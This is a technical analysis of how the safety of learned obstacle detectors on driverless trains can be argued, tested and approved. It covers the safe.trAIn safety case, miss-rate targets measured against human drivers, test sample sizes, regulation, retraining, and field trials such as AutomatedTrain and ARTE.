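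The safe.trAIn project built an example safety case for an obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led this work, reports in *Safe.trAIn* that the case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a broad claim, such as "the detector is safe enough", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

In *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a keynote talk from Siemens, the detector should find people on the track and heavy obstacles that could hurt passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks and cars. The safety argument combines five kinds of evidence: a controlled development process, redundant detectors, some understanding of why the system produces its outputs, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The aim was for strong evidence of one kind to make up for weak evidence of another.

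Such evidence is hard to interpret. In one experiment on understanding, the team measured how strongly the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" influenced a model's "obstacle" category. Both had the same score, which Zeller takes to mean that the category responds to a context they share. The model might also detect a boulder if that context is "something solid between the rails", but it might fail on another line if the context is a feature of the training scenes.

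### Turning a concern into a requirement

The safety case is organised around 22 "AI safety concerns", properties of learned systems that could make them unsafe. The project took most of these concerns from earlier research, and the table groups them by where they arise.

| Where they arise | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Planning | Poorly specified ODD, poorly planned performance requirements, thin documentation, too little transparency |
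| Data | Untrustworthy sources, poor understanding of the data, bias, wrong labels, missing conditions, bad splits between training and test data, synthetic data that differ from reality |
| Model | Poor design choices, overfitting or underfitting, lack of explainability, unreliability in corner cases, lack of robustness, uncertainty |
| Integration and service | Hardware problems, integration errors, problems with operational data, data drift, concept drift |

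A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, therefore describe a four-step method:

1. A team of AI, safety and railway experts selects the concerns that apply to the system.
2. They break each concern into specific goals.
3. They turn each goal into a verifiable requirement, which is either met or not met.
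4. Developers measure the system against the requirements, fix what fails and measure again.

They worked through three concerns for the project's track detector, a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to the track.

| Concern | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A person has checked more than x% of the labels |
| Wrong labels | Training on deliberately worsened labels changes the score by no more than a set amount |
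| Synthetic data | The scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a set amount |
| Synthetic data | The network's internal activity is similar for real and synthetic images |
| Lack of robustness | The score reaches a set minimum in every adverse condition listed in the ODD |

The last requirement addresses covariate shift directly. If D_i is a set of images for condition i, such as rain or a dirty lens, and S is the detector's score, then

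S(D_i) ≥ v_i for every condition i.

As with micro-ODDs, each condition has its own minimum v_i. Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for these minimums and leave them to expert judgement. They warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because the threshold's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. An assessor can therefore verify that a detector meets a requirement without knowing whether the requirement is strict enough.

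The requirements also depend on one another. Real images of every adverse condition are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues would simulate the conditions by altering ordinary images, for example by changing the brightness. The robustness result can therefore be no stronger than the evidence that altered images resemble real ones.

### What safe.trAIn could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer identify methods for dealing with 17 of the 22 concerns. They rule out concept drift, a judgement that holds for obstacles better than for driving rules. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the other four:

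- **Synthetic data.** Methods for measuring the gap between synthetic and real images exist, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows convincingly that the gap is harmless.
- **Corner cases.** Developers need a way to find the rare, difficult situations within the ODD and then show that the detector handles them. In service, they also need reliable detection of situations that were absent from training.
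- **Uncertainty.** A safety case should cover noise in the data, gaps in what the model has learned and doubt about whether the model fits its surroundings. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project did not address this, although Zeller's talk mentions a partial implementation in the component that combines the detectors.
- **Data drift.** The train needs a monitor that notices, in real time, when the detector gets worse or the inputs change. Such monitors existed in the literature, but the project had not applied them to its train.

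All four are largely about distribution shift, so the evidence is weakest for conditions that developers can't name or sample.

The project did develop a monitor for unfamiliar objects, called PROWL. It stores typical features, extracted by a large pre-trained vision network, for each kind of object in the ODD, and flags anything that matches none of them. In Zeller's examples, it flagged a shopping cart, a signal box, and a person whose pose hid some of the usual features. Flagging the person would be harmless if the train treated every flagged object on the track as an obstacle. These examples show that the idea can work, but Zeller gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

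Noticing a fall in performance is the harder of a drift monitor's two jobs. Misses are easy to count on a labelled test set, but in service, a failure to detect a person goes unrecorded unless another sensor, a member of staff or a collision reveals it. A monitor can compare this month's images with last year's without labels, but a change in the images may be harmless.

Fraunhofer IKS describes the project more confidently, as a demonstration of how to develop and validate trustworthy AI for safety-critical rail use. Partners from the TÜVs (German inspection organisations) also wrote a conceptual assessment, which can support the structure of the argument but is not an approval. Four branches of the argument still lack evidence.

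### As safe as a driver

European law requires developers to justify each risk but sets no maximum miss rate for an obstacle detector. Developers must justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find no code of practice for safety-critical learned systems. They also consider driverless metros too different for this comparison, because metros run on protected track. That leaves an explicit estimate or a comparison with human drivers.

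Tagiew and Balaji argue that the law allows the second option. The regulation requires similar functions and interfaces, not identical ones, and they report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to an eye. A system that relies on lidar would need an additional justification and would still have to be at least as safe. The regulation also requires similar operating and environmental conditions, which in effect guards against distribution shift in the benchmark. For example, a benchmark measured on slow rural lines may not count for a fast main line.

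The safe.trAIn project took "overall as good as driver" as its target and translated it into a 1% probability of failure on demand. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the project counts failures per obstacle instead of per hour. Zeller equates this probability with 1 − recall, measured over a set of test scenarios. The result therefore depends on what counts as a successful detection. If a train at 160 km/h detects a person at 50 m, this could count as a success even though the train cannot stop in time.

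The origin of the 1% is hard to trace. Zeller attributes it to a German study called ATO-Risk "and further analysis". But Braband writes in *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* that the contract for ATO-Risk ruled out deriving safety targets for technical components. The number must therefore come largely from the further analysis, and neither Zeller nor Thomas and Conrad give the calculation.

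Thomas and Conrad mention two other figures for drivers. A simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors per hour would lead to fairly strict targets for a detector. However, a statistical study suggests that drivers avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility, which would support much looser targets.

### Where the 30% comes from

The accident figures that Tagiew and Balaji cite come from *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024). Its actual estimate is 28%, based on 611 accidents in one European region between January 2022 and January 2024. The operator's list had 921 accidents, but the rest lacked a usable location.

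Railways record collisions but rarely the obstacles that drivers avoided, so nobody knows the total number of obstacles. Lahneche and colleagues inferred it from two assumptions. Drivers never stop in time at night or in curves, so every obstacle there leads to a collision. Obstacles are also equally common in good and poor visibility. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility, meaning by day on straight track, is then

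R = 1 − (collision rate in good visibility) / (collision rate in poor visibility).

Good visibility made up 41.55% of train running but only 33.72% of the accidents, so

R = 1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28%.

Multiplying this by the 41.55% of running in good visibility gives 12% for all conditions. The published interval of 16% to 40% accounts for the limited number of accidents but not for possible errors in the assumptions.

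The assumption that obstacles are equally common in good and poor visibility is fragile. If they were 40% more common in poor visibility, the same data would mean that drivers avoid no collisions. Collisions with wild animals are among the three most frequent types in the data, and many animals are active at night. The published percentages give about 206 daytime accidents on straight track and 175 in curves. Comparing only these gives an estimate of 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 38%, so animals at night don't explain the whole effect.

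The assumption about curves probably makes drivers look worse than they are. Lahneche and colleagues apparently counted any track with a radius below 10 km as a curve. If trees or walls stand 5 m from the middle of the track, a driver on a curve of radius r metres can see about √(8 × r × 5) metres ahead. This gives 200 m for a radius of 1 km, but over 600 m for 10 km, which is enough for many trains to stop. If drivers in fact avoid 10% of collisions in poor visibility, the estimate for good visibility rises to 36% and the overall estimate rises from 12% to 21%.

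Stones thrown at trains and rocks that fall onto them also lower the estimate, because the accident categories include them even though no driver can avoid them by braking. The study doesn't account for line speed, and four of its six authors worked at Futurail, a company that develops autonomous trains and would benefit from a low benchmark.

The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring drivers close to avoiding 99% of collisions. Field measurements support this, and Tagiew concludes from them that a driver at 130 km/h can avoid hitting a stationary car only by day, and only if its paint stands out. In Japanese accident statistics listed by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers noticed fallen rocks at a median distance of 30 m, although such statistics presumably leave out rocks that drivers saw in time.

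### Comparing the targets

Failures per hour and failures per obstacle can be compared only if we know how often trains meet obstacles. Lahneche and colleagues estimate that about 140 trains ran in the region, each for 7.5 hours a day. Combining those running hours with the 921 recorded accidents and the paper's estimate of avoided collisions gives about one obstacle per 750 hours of running. This figure is rough and counts animals and thrown stones as obstacles.

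At that frequency, a detector that fails on 1% of obstacles would fail about once in 75,000 hours, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That rate is about 130 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour that *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* applied to freight trains, but about 90 times lower than the rate for drivers, who collided with something about once in 850 hours.

The assumed human error rate is a poor basis for a requirement because "error" is not defined, so the rate can support almost any target. If 10⁻³ per hour is the rate of failures to avoid an obstacle, it is close to the collision rate in this region. If it is the rate of all lapses of attention, and each lapse lasts one minute, drivers are inattentive about 0.002% of the time. They would then overlook only about that share of obstacles, and the 1% target would be 600 times too lenient.

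Lahneche and colleagues argue that expectations for autonomous trains should reflect what drivers can do. That is fair when an obstacle appears too late for any train to avoid it. But an overall average is too weak a requirement, because a detector could match drivers' 12% by avoiding many collisions at night while missing people in a station whom any driver would see at 30 km/h. Comparing the detector with drivers separately in each condition would prevent this.

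Better data on drivers may come from work on a German specification for human performance, DIN SPEC 91516. Thomas and Conrad expect looser targets to need solid data and acceptance by authorities and the public. People may well tolerate a driver's limits more readily than a machine's, even if the machine performs better.

### How many tests a 1% claim needs

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of n obstacles is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a bound of 1% with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a detector with p = 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

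0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

*The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) gives the rule that n tests without an error support an upper bound of 3/n on the error rate. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires testing about 3,000 obstacles without an error.

A test that allows no misses often rejects good detectors. Testers can allow a few misses if they use more obstacles and fix the number in advance.

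| Misses allowed | Obstacles needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore needs a detector several times better than the target.

The tests must also be independent. Two hundred images of one person on one approach count as hardly more than one obstacle. The R2DATO test on newer German images had only about three independent scenes, so even a perfect score would not have supported a 1% claim.

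Most importantly, the bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. For example, a detector might find every obstacle in clear weather but miss 10% of those in fog. If 2% of the test obstacles are in fog, its overall miss rate is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of finding all 299. In a valley where 20% of obstacles are in fog, it misses 2% of them overall, twice the target.

Braband and Schäbe require a representative sample, a fixed model and an unchanging operating environment. No open railway's environment stays the same for decades, so a statistical bound is better understood as valid for a limited time, which depends on how fast the line and the sensors change. Braband and Schäbe consider the statistical approach feasible where data are easy to collect, but only for low safety levels. Higher levels would usually need a mathematical model of how the system behaves, which is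 hard to produce for a neural network.

Real obstacles are hard to collect. At one per 750 hours, a single train would need about 80 years in shadow mode to encounter 299 of them. All 140 trains in Lahneche and colleagues' region would need about seven months, and many of the obstacles would be animals. Staging obstacles is faster, but testers then have to justify the conditions they choose. A German project that runs until April 2027, described in DLR's *ATO application scenarios*, aims to produce a method for choosing test scenarios for automated trains, not a finished set of tests that a train must pass.

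### What the French authority asks for

EPSF starts from the principle that a new system must not make the railway less safe. It authorises a whole vehicle or fixed installation, never a learned component by itself, so a developer can't get a detector certified once and then install it in any train without further argument. Boucault and colleagues set out four requirements and list many questions that EPSF has not yet answered.

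| Requirement | Some of the open questions | Position of safe.trAIn |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate a level of accuracy for a stated area of use | Do the training data represent that area? How many tests are enough? | A 1% target and methods for most concerns |
| Monitor the system so that accuracy lasts | Is continuous monitoring of the real world possible? Does certification need periodic review? | No drift monitor applied to the train |
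| Be able to reproduce the system's behaviour after an accident | Is it necessary and sufficient to freeze learning? Which data should the train record? | A plan to store models, data and test results |
| Give staff the skills and tools to judge the output | What training do they need? Can the system tell whether it is within its area of use? | Explanation methods tried, but no proof of reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs |

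For now, the case for freezing models in service is fairly clear. If a model changes in service, as the adaptive controller on the Xi'an metro does, investigators may be unable to recreate the version that was running during an accident unless the system saves every state. Freezing is probably necessary for a statistical safety argument, but it isn't sufficient, because operating conditions can still change.

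Reproducing an accident also requires the inputs the detector received. One uncompressed colour camera with 8 million pixels and ten images a second produces about 860 GB an hour. A train could keep only the last ten minutes, about 144 GB, and save them after an emergency brake or a collision. Lossy compression would save space, but the replayed images would differ slightly from the originals, and the detector might produce a different output. The train could avoid this by running the detector on the same compressed images it stores.

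The railway needs regular samples of ordinary running as well as a short recording around each accident, which would serve investigators well but would not reveal gradual drift. Reviewers could periodically compare these samples with the data used for approval. Reviews at fixed intervals are easy to administer but could miss a change that comes soon after a review, so a new windscreen or signal type should also trigger a review.

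### Standards and the AI Act

Existing standards settle few of these questions. The European standard for rail software, EN 50716 (2023), discusses AI in an annex, but Zeller and Schnitzer describe this discussion as abstract. Thomas and Conrad find no guidance in the standard on when developers may use AI or how assessors should certify it. Some of the standard's ordinary tests are also meaningless for neural networks. For example, testers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code, but a single image can run almost all of a network's code.

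Road vehicles have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). It organises the safety argument into four phases: choosing the AI approach, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying the system. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it doesn't specify which AI safety requirements a system must meet. It also doesn't formally apply to trains, although Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt ideas from other industries.

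Zeller's talk describes the use of AI on driverless trains as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. However, most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to AI systems covered by the directive on rail interoperability, as they do for many other products. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rail rules on AI safety components. Train makers would therefore face detailed duties on matters such as data quality and robustness through rail legislation.

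Braband and Schäbe argue that solving the problem under today's standards may be faster than waiting for new ones. This seems right for hardware, ordinary software and the safety process as a whole. It is less convincing for choosing thresholds, because without new standards each developer would negotiate separate numbers with each assessor.

### Retraining and re-approval

Learned models need updates more often than railways are used to approving them. According to Zeller and colleagues, railways update safety-critical software only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long. They expect developers to retrain a model whenever service reveals an error, the surroundings change or new rules demand further tests. Their proposed process, called safe MLOps, connects these updates to the safety case:

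1. Engineers define the ODD, the hazards and the safety requirements.
2. They prepare data, train a model and verify it separately.
3. They combine it with the conventional software and test the result in simulation, then on the train's actual hardware.
4. They run it in shadow mode on a train, and later let it control the train in tests.
5. An independent assessor reviews the updated safety case.
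6. The train enters service, and a monitor collects unfamiliar situations for the next round of training.

Software can repeat many of the tests automatically and add the results to the safety case. People still have to judge some of the results, and the assessment remains independent. Zeller and colleagues leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results when part of the system has changed. Retraining can introduce errors elsewhere, so testing only what the update was meant to fix would not be enough.

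Suppose a detector's miss rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month as the camera ages and the line changes. It reaches 1% after five months. If retraining, testing and approval take nine months, a replacement will be ready by then only if developers start work on it four months before the first model enters service.

Faster paperwork would solve only part of the problem. Developers can replay recorded obstacles to a new model within hours, but once they have trained on an obstacle, they can't use it as an independent test. If they choose among many models by their scores on the same recordings, the best score will overstate that model's performance. Collecting a fresh set of 299 real obstacles would take the regional fleet another seven months. An assessor could shorten the wait by keeping a set of recordings secret and returning only a pass or a fail, though even that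 set would slowly go out of date.

Conventional parts of the train have a similar problem with feedback. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) examined the software that drives the train, leaving perception to a separate team. The design assumed that the lowest safety level was enough for this software, but the analysts could not confirm this. An earlier project had raised concerns about the same functions, and some were still unresolved in the next version of the specification because designers and safety experts hardly worked together. If known problems can persist from one version of a written specification to the next, the two groups will need to cooperate much more closely when a model is retrained every few months.

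While a new model awaits approval, the railway can restrict how it uses the old one. If the detector is unreliable on a new type of signal, trains could slow down before each of those signals, whose positions are on the map. If a camera has aged, the depot can replace it. Neither measure requires a new model, but the approved safety case must already include the restrictions, and someone has to notice the problem before it causes an accident.

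## Field trials and driverless trains in service

Trials on real track can show whether the sensors, software and brakes of a driverless train work together. Railways in Germany have run such trials at low speed but have published little about how often the software misses an obstacle or how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Driverless trains in regular service have a much longer record, but most hardly ever meet an obstacle.

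### AutomatedTrain

AutomatedTrain was a German research project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million in public funding. Marc Ludwig, Siemens Mobility's head of rail infrastructure, concludes in the company's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". The Dutch news report *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) describes the result as proof that GoA4 is technically possible on regular railway infrastructure.

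The trial conditions were narrower than this suggests. *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from the rail industry's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes a route from a siding to the first platform at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. A Mireo, an electric regional train, prepared itself for service and drove the route at up to 40 km/h. The track had ETCS, the environment was "protected", and a safety driver was on board. The partners also demonstrated the train at a freight railway's site in Berlin-Spandau.

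A train travelling at 40 km/h can stop in about 69 m, so the trial did not require recognising a person from a few pixels.

The train monitors the track with cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and compares what it detects with a digital map. If something is on its track, it can sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. The map helps the software recognise a signal post as part of the railway, but someone has to survey the line first. A Siemens platform called AVVO puts the train into a safe state after a malfunction, but a detector that misses a person would probably not trigger this response.

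Neither the handbook nor Siemens Mobility's announcement gives the distance the train covered, the number of obstacles it met or the number it missed. The trial is good evidence that the parts work together at low speed on a prepared route, but it provides no miss rate to compare with a safety target.

The project equipped another train for the public network, a Class 430 from the Stuttgart S-Bahn. Its equipment includes six lidars and two infrared cameras in a box on the front, and more cameras behind the windscreen (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain*, 2026). Before the train left the manufacturer's site in Hennigsdorf, a driver took it past obstacles on the track at up to 20 km/h. Since February 2026 it has recorded data between Esslingen and Kirchheim. A qualified driver drives every run there because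 the train is not authorised for driverless operation, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026).

The partners also worked on sensor ageing, one of the gaps in the safe.trAIn safety case. The handbook describes a test bench at the Technical University of Dresden where researchers expose real sensors to faults and bad weather, then measure how well software predicts the sensors' decline. Such a system could warn early of a failing lidar, but it would not react to a boulder in front of a healthy sensor.

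### Signals on a public line, obstacles on a test track

An earlier project, ARTE, came closer to ordinary operation. *Automatisiert fahrende Regionalzüge in Niedersachsen*, the train maker Alstom's final report on its part of the project, describes a 20-year-old diesel train that drove itself at GoA3 between Northeim and Bodenfelde, on a regional line without ETCS. The software read the lineside signals, while a safety driver and a test manager stayed in the cab.

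In the final runs, the train approached signals about 110 times, and the software read them correctly each time. The approaches were not independent, because the train passed the same signals repeatedly and ran only by day. If they had been independent, the result would have supported an upper bound of about 2.7% on the error rate. The dangerous mistake is to read a stop signal as permission to proceed, and only some of the 110 approaches can have been to signals showing stop.

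The project also avoided one kind of shift when it chose the line. The team had to record the signals for a digital map before the runs, so it ruled out several lines where new signalling equipment was due between the recording and the runs. That was sensible for a first trial, but it meant the runs could not show what the software does when a signal changes after the survey, which is one of the French safety authority's concerns.

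Alstom tried out obstacle detection only on its own test track in Salzgitter, using a model of a bull. Safety rules kept the team from placing obstacles on the public line. The same split runs through AutomatedTrain:

| Trial | Track | Who drove | Staged obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomatedTrain, Mireo | Test sites | Software, with a safety driver | Number not published |
| AutomatedTrain, Class 430 | Manufacturer's site | Driver | Yes |
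| AutomatedTrain, Class 430 | Public line | Driver | None reported |
| ARTE | Test track | Software | Model bull |
| ARTE | Public line | Software, with a safety driver | None |

Estimating the miss rate in service requires obstacles in realistic surroundings, but almost all the obstacles appear in surroundings that the developers control. Developers could come closer to service conditions by closing a public line for a night and staging obstacles at its actual curves and crossings, though this would be expensive and would cover only that night's weather.

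Other trials have stayed close to depots. Claij reports that in 2023 a train built by CAF drove itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station in the Netherlands, without passengers. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) announces tests in a Cologne depot, where a person drives a high-speed train remotely, assisted by learned obstacle detection. Alstom also expects to start with remote driving and depot movements. It mentions 2032 as the target date for European rules on GoA3 and GoA4 main-line operation.

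Starting in depots makes sense because, at low speeds, trains don't need to detect obstacles from as far away and collisions are less severe. But depot data don't represent main lines well. Many of the people in a depot are staff in safety jackets who know that trains are moving, whereas a trespasser on a main line at night may wear dark clothes and not expect a train.

### Shadow mode

The Class 430 runs in shadow mode on the public line, with its detector disconnected from the train's controls. A test module determines what reaction each detection would trigger, such as sounding the horn or applying the emergency brake. The sensors produce about 1.5 GB of data per second, and the train sends the recordings to the data centre by Wi-Fi when it is parked.

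Shadow mode is especially good at measuring false alarms. If the software would have braked for an obstacle and the train then passes the spot without hitting anything, the alarm was probably false. Developers can check the recording to rule out an animal that ran away in time. Every hour of ordinary running adds data, including hours with naturally occurring rain, snow and low sun.

Misses are harder to count because the software does not record them. To find them, developers can review the moments when the driver sounded the horn or braked, or compare the camera data with the lidar data.

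The driver's reactions also limit the evidence about the software. Suppose a driver at 40 km/h sees a person on the track 240 m ahead, the median daytime distance in the German field experiments, and sounds the horn, and the person steps aside. The software would have had to detect the person by the time the train was about 69 m away, but by then the track is empty. If the software had not reacted before the horn, nobody can tell whether it would have reacted in time.

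The driver's effect on the images matters less for a fast train. At 160 km/h, the software has to detect a person 1.1 km away, and the train takes another 19 seconds to reach the point where the driver would typically notice them. The images during those seconds are much the same whoever is driving, so shadow mode can test long-range detection fairly well. It is a weaker test of the last-moment detection that a depot train needs at low speed.

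Shadow mode also does not show what the software's own driving would cause. If a driverless train brakes for a shadow on the ballast, it may stop on a stretch where trains never normally stop. The barriers at the next level crossing may then stay down for ten minutes, and some people will walk around them. On a shadow-mode train, the driver ignores the false alarm, so none of this happens. In imitation-learning terms, the recordings show states from the driver's distribution, d_π*, rather than the software's, d_π.

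The two AutomatedTrain vehicles allow an unusually direct test of covariate shift. They have nearly identical sensors but different software, and Weinbeer and colleagues plan to run each train's software on the other's raw data to check that a model has not just memorised its training data. Because the trains are shaped differently, some sensors are mounted in different places, so the engineers first convert the measurements to a common coordinate system. This conversion can correct for a sensor's position, but a lower camera still has a more limited view over the top of a platform. If the partners published each program's miss rates on both sets of data, railways would have a field estimate of how much a change of vehicle degrades detection.

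### Near misses as a source of rare events

Near misses are more frequent than collisions, so recordings of them can supply some of the dangerous situations that ordinary footage lacks. *Near-incident detection in railroad environments*, by Wang, D’Amicantonio and Bondarev, describes a near miss as a situation in which the driver of a moving train takes emergency action, such as sounding the horn or braking, to avoid a collision. Unlike staged scenes, these recordings show people who did not expect the train, in the light and weather at the time.

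Drivers usually decide what to report, so one may report every person close to the rails and another only those who jumped clear. People the driver never noticed are missing from the collection, though those cases would be among the most useful for training a detector.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a tool that finds near misses in video from a camera on the train. It detects people and vehicles, finds the train's own track and estimates the distance of every pixel from the camera. It then uses the track as a ruler, because the rails are 1.435 m apart. If they are 40 pixels apart in the image at a person's distance, and the person is 60 pixels from the track, the gap is

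60 / 40 × 1.435 m = 2.2 m.

An operator could apply one distance limit to all trains instead of relying on each driver's judgement. The limit would have to be chosen carefully at stations, because Wang and colleagues measured 0.8 m between the track and the platform edge, and a limit of 1 m would flag everyone waiting near the edge. Their 680 test images also come from stations and contain 2,058 labelled people but only 20 vehicles. This makes them a poor test for level crossings, which accounted for 84 of the 200 serious incidents on Dutch railways in 2023.

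The tool relies on a learned detector, so it tends to leave out the people whom learned detectors miss. The next model would learn little about the current model's failures from recordings collected only this way. Operators would do better to save a recording whenever the tool or a member of staff flags an event, or the horn or emergency brake is used. Even then, few of the recordings would show people who received no warning.

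### Detecting that the train has hit something

A driver can feel or hear when the train runs over something. Cameras and lidar may miss this because the object disappears beneath the front of the train. A driverless train needs another way to detect it, so that it can stop and call for help.

In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether sensors on a freight wagon could detect when it ran over an object. A locomotive pushed the wagon up to speed on a test track and let it roll over animal bones, roof tiles, birch sticks, strips of wood and pieces of steel 6 to 30 mm high. The wagon crossed each object twice at 5, 10 and 15 km/h, producing 60 events. The researchers compared these with 96 events from normal running, such as passing over switches.

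The researchers fitted 42 sensors but used only the accelerometers for the evaluation. The microphones also picked up trains on other tracks, and the lasers aimed at the rail sometimes gave a stronger signal with no object present than with one. A small neural network classified the vibrations. Two simpler methods compared five measures of vibration with fixed thresholds and took a majority vote. One of these methods first divided the measures by the wagon's speed.

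| Method | Mean accuracy over all sensors | Worst sensor | Best sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.6% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Thresholds | 85.3% | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| Thresholds adjusted for speed | 88.6% | 77.6% | 97.2% |

Sensors on the wheel bearings did best, because no springs damp the vibrations there.

The network would probably score lower in service. Herrmann and colleagues assigned events to training and testing at random, so about 40% of the test events had the same object and speed as an event in the training data. Testing on a kind of object left out of training would have been harder and more informative. They warn that the network may have overfitted to so few events and that signals may differ at higher speeds.

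Accuracy also combines missed objects with false alarms. If 0.4% of switches caused a false alarm, a train that crosses 200 switches a day would average four unnecessary stops every five days.

In a follow-up, *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr*, Winkler-Höhn, Lauer and colleagues (2025) report on 168 further runs over objects, including a bicycle, a shopping trolley and a piece of concrete. The strongest vibration comes when the wheel drops back onto the rail after the object has lifted it. This vibration stands out clearly on smooth, well-maintained main lines, but on worn track normal running shakes the wheels so much that the method can detect only very large events.

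This is covariate shift in vibration data. Shunting areas have some of the roughest track, so the method will probably work worst where driverless running is likely to start. Winkler-Höhn and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for detecting impacts at the front of the train according to track quality. This would reduce false alarms on rough track but miss more real impacts.

The method can also miss an object that the train pushes aside, and Herrmann and colleagues point out that this object could be a person. Sensors at the front of the train would have to detect such an impact.

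Despite these limits, collision sensors would help with distribution shift, a benefit the researchers do not emphasise. If the train hits something that its obstacle detector did not report, developers get a confirmed detection failure with a time, a place and a recording.

### Metros and ore trains

Winkler-Höhn and colleagues count more than 80 driverless metro lines in 48 cities. Platform barriers, tunnels and viaducts allow these lines to be run on the assumption that the track is clear, so the trains rarely need to recognise anything. In Nuremberg, according to Herrmann and colleagues, a bracket just above the track folds back if it strikes an object. The bracket contains no learned model and reacts only after contact.

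New projects rely on the same kind of protection. ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) describes Honolulu's elevated driverless line and a nearly $1 billion plan for Washington's Red Line that includes barriers to keep passengers off the track. Red Line trains could run without staff in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. A 2009 collision on the same line killed nine people, and investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. Metro accidents like this one offer lessons about signalling and maintenance for every railway, but no evidence about obstacle detection.

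Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in the same article that trains on fixed rails should be much easier to automate than road vehicles. He is right about steering and about metros on closed track, but on an open line, a train's long braking distance makes perception harder than it is for a car.

Rio Tinto's ore trains in Western Australia are a closer comparison. They are up to 2.4 km long and run at GoA4 on an ordinary railway that the company adapted for driverless operation. Winkler-Höhn and colleagues describe them as the only GoA4 operation on a main line. The line crosses a remote, thinly populated region, and Rio Tinto has upgraded its public level crossings and fitted them with cameras, so much of the protection is beside the track. Herrmann and colleagues, citing a patent and a report on Rio Tinto's trains, describe an accelerometer at the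 front that registers a collision. The train then sends images to a control centre, where a person judges what happened.

A better detector on the locomotive could prevent only some collisions, because heavy trains need a long distance to stop. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.2 m/s² needs about 1.2 km. The ore trains show that a main line can run without drivers for years if few people come near it. This is useful evidence for other remote freight lines, but less so for suburban lines, which carry passengers and have far more people beside the track.

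A simple formula shows why a good record on protected track cannot be carried over. If a train meets λ obstacles per hour and fails to avoid a share m of them, it has

λ × m collisions per hour.

Suppose a metro train meets an obstacle once in 100,000 hours. With no detector at all (m = 1), it would have one collision in that time. The same train would have about 133 collisions on the open lines in Lahneche and colleagues' data, where it would meet an obstacle roughly once every 750 hours. The metro's record is therefore mostly evidence of a low obstacle rate (λ), but the safety case for an open line depends on m.

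### What a supervised trial can prove

A train in a short trial will rarely meet an obstacle by chance. If the run from siding to platform is 1 km long, 100 runs at 40 km/h add up to two and a half hours of driving. If a train meets one obstacle per 750 hours of driving on average, the chance of meeting one during the trial is about 0.3%.

Staged obstacles help test a detector, but a handful is too few to show that its miss rate is low. A detector that misses one obstacle in ten has a 35% chance of finding all ten in a ten-obstacle test. Finding all ten shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 26%. Developers also choose the objects and usually know that the software can recognise them. Outsiders could make the test harder by choosing the objects and hiding their positions from the developers.

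A supervisor on board makes a trial safer but its results harder to interpret. When the supervisor brakes for a person, no one can be sure whether the software would have braked a second later or not at all. Replaying the sensor data can show whether the software had detected the person by then, but not what it would have detected as the train got closer. A cautious supervisor will intervene early, which leaves more cases where the software's response is unknown. Trial reports should therefore give the number of interventions and the distance to the obstacle at each one.

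Permission to run a trial also doesn't show how well the detector works. Authorities could accept ARTE's runs because a safety driver could take over at any time, and the Class 430 kept its existing authorisation because its detector cannot influence the train. Both safety arguments would have held even if the detectors had found nothing.

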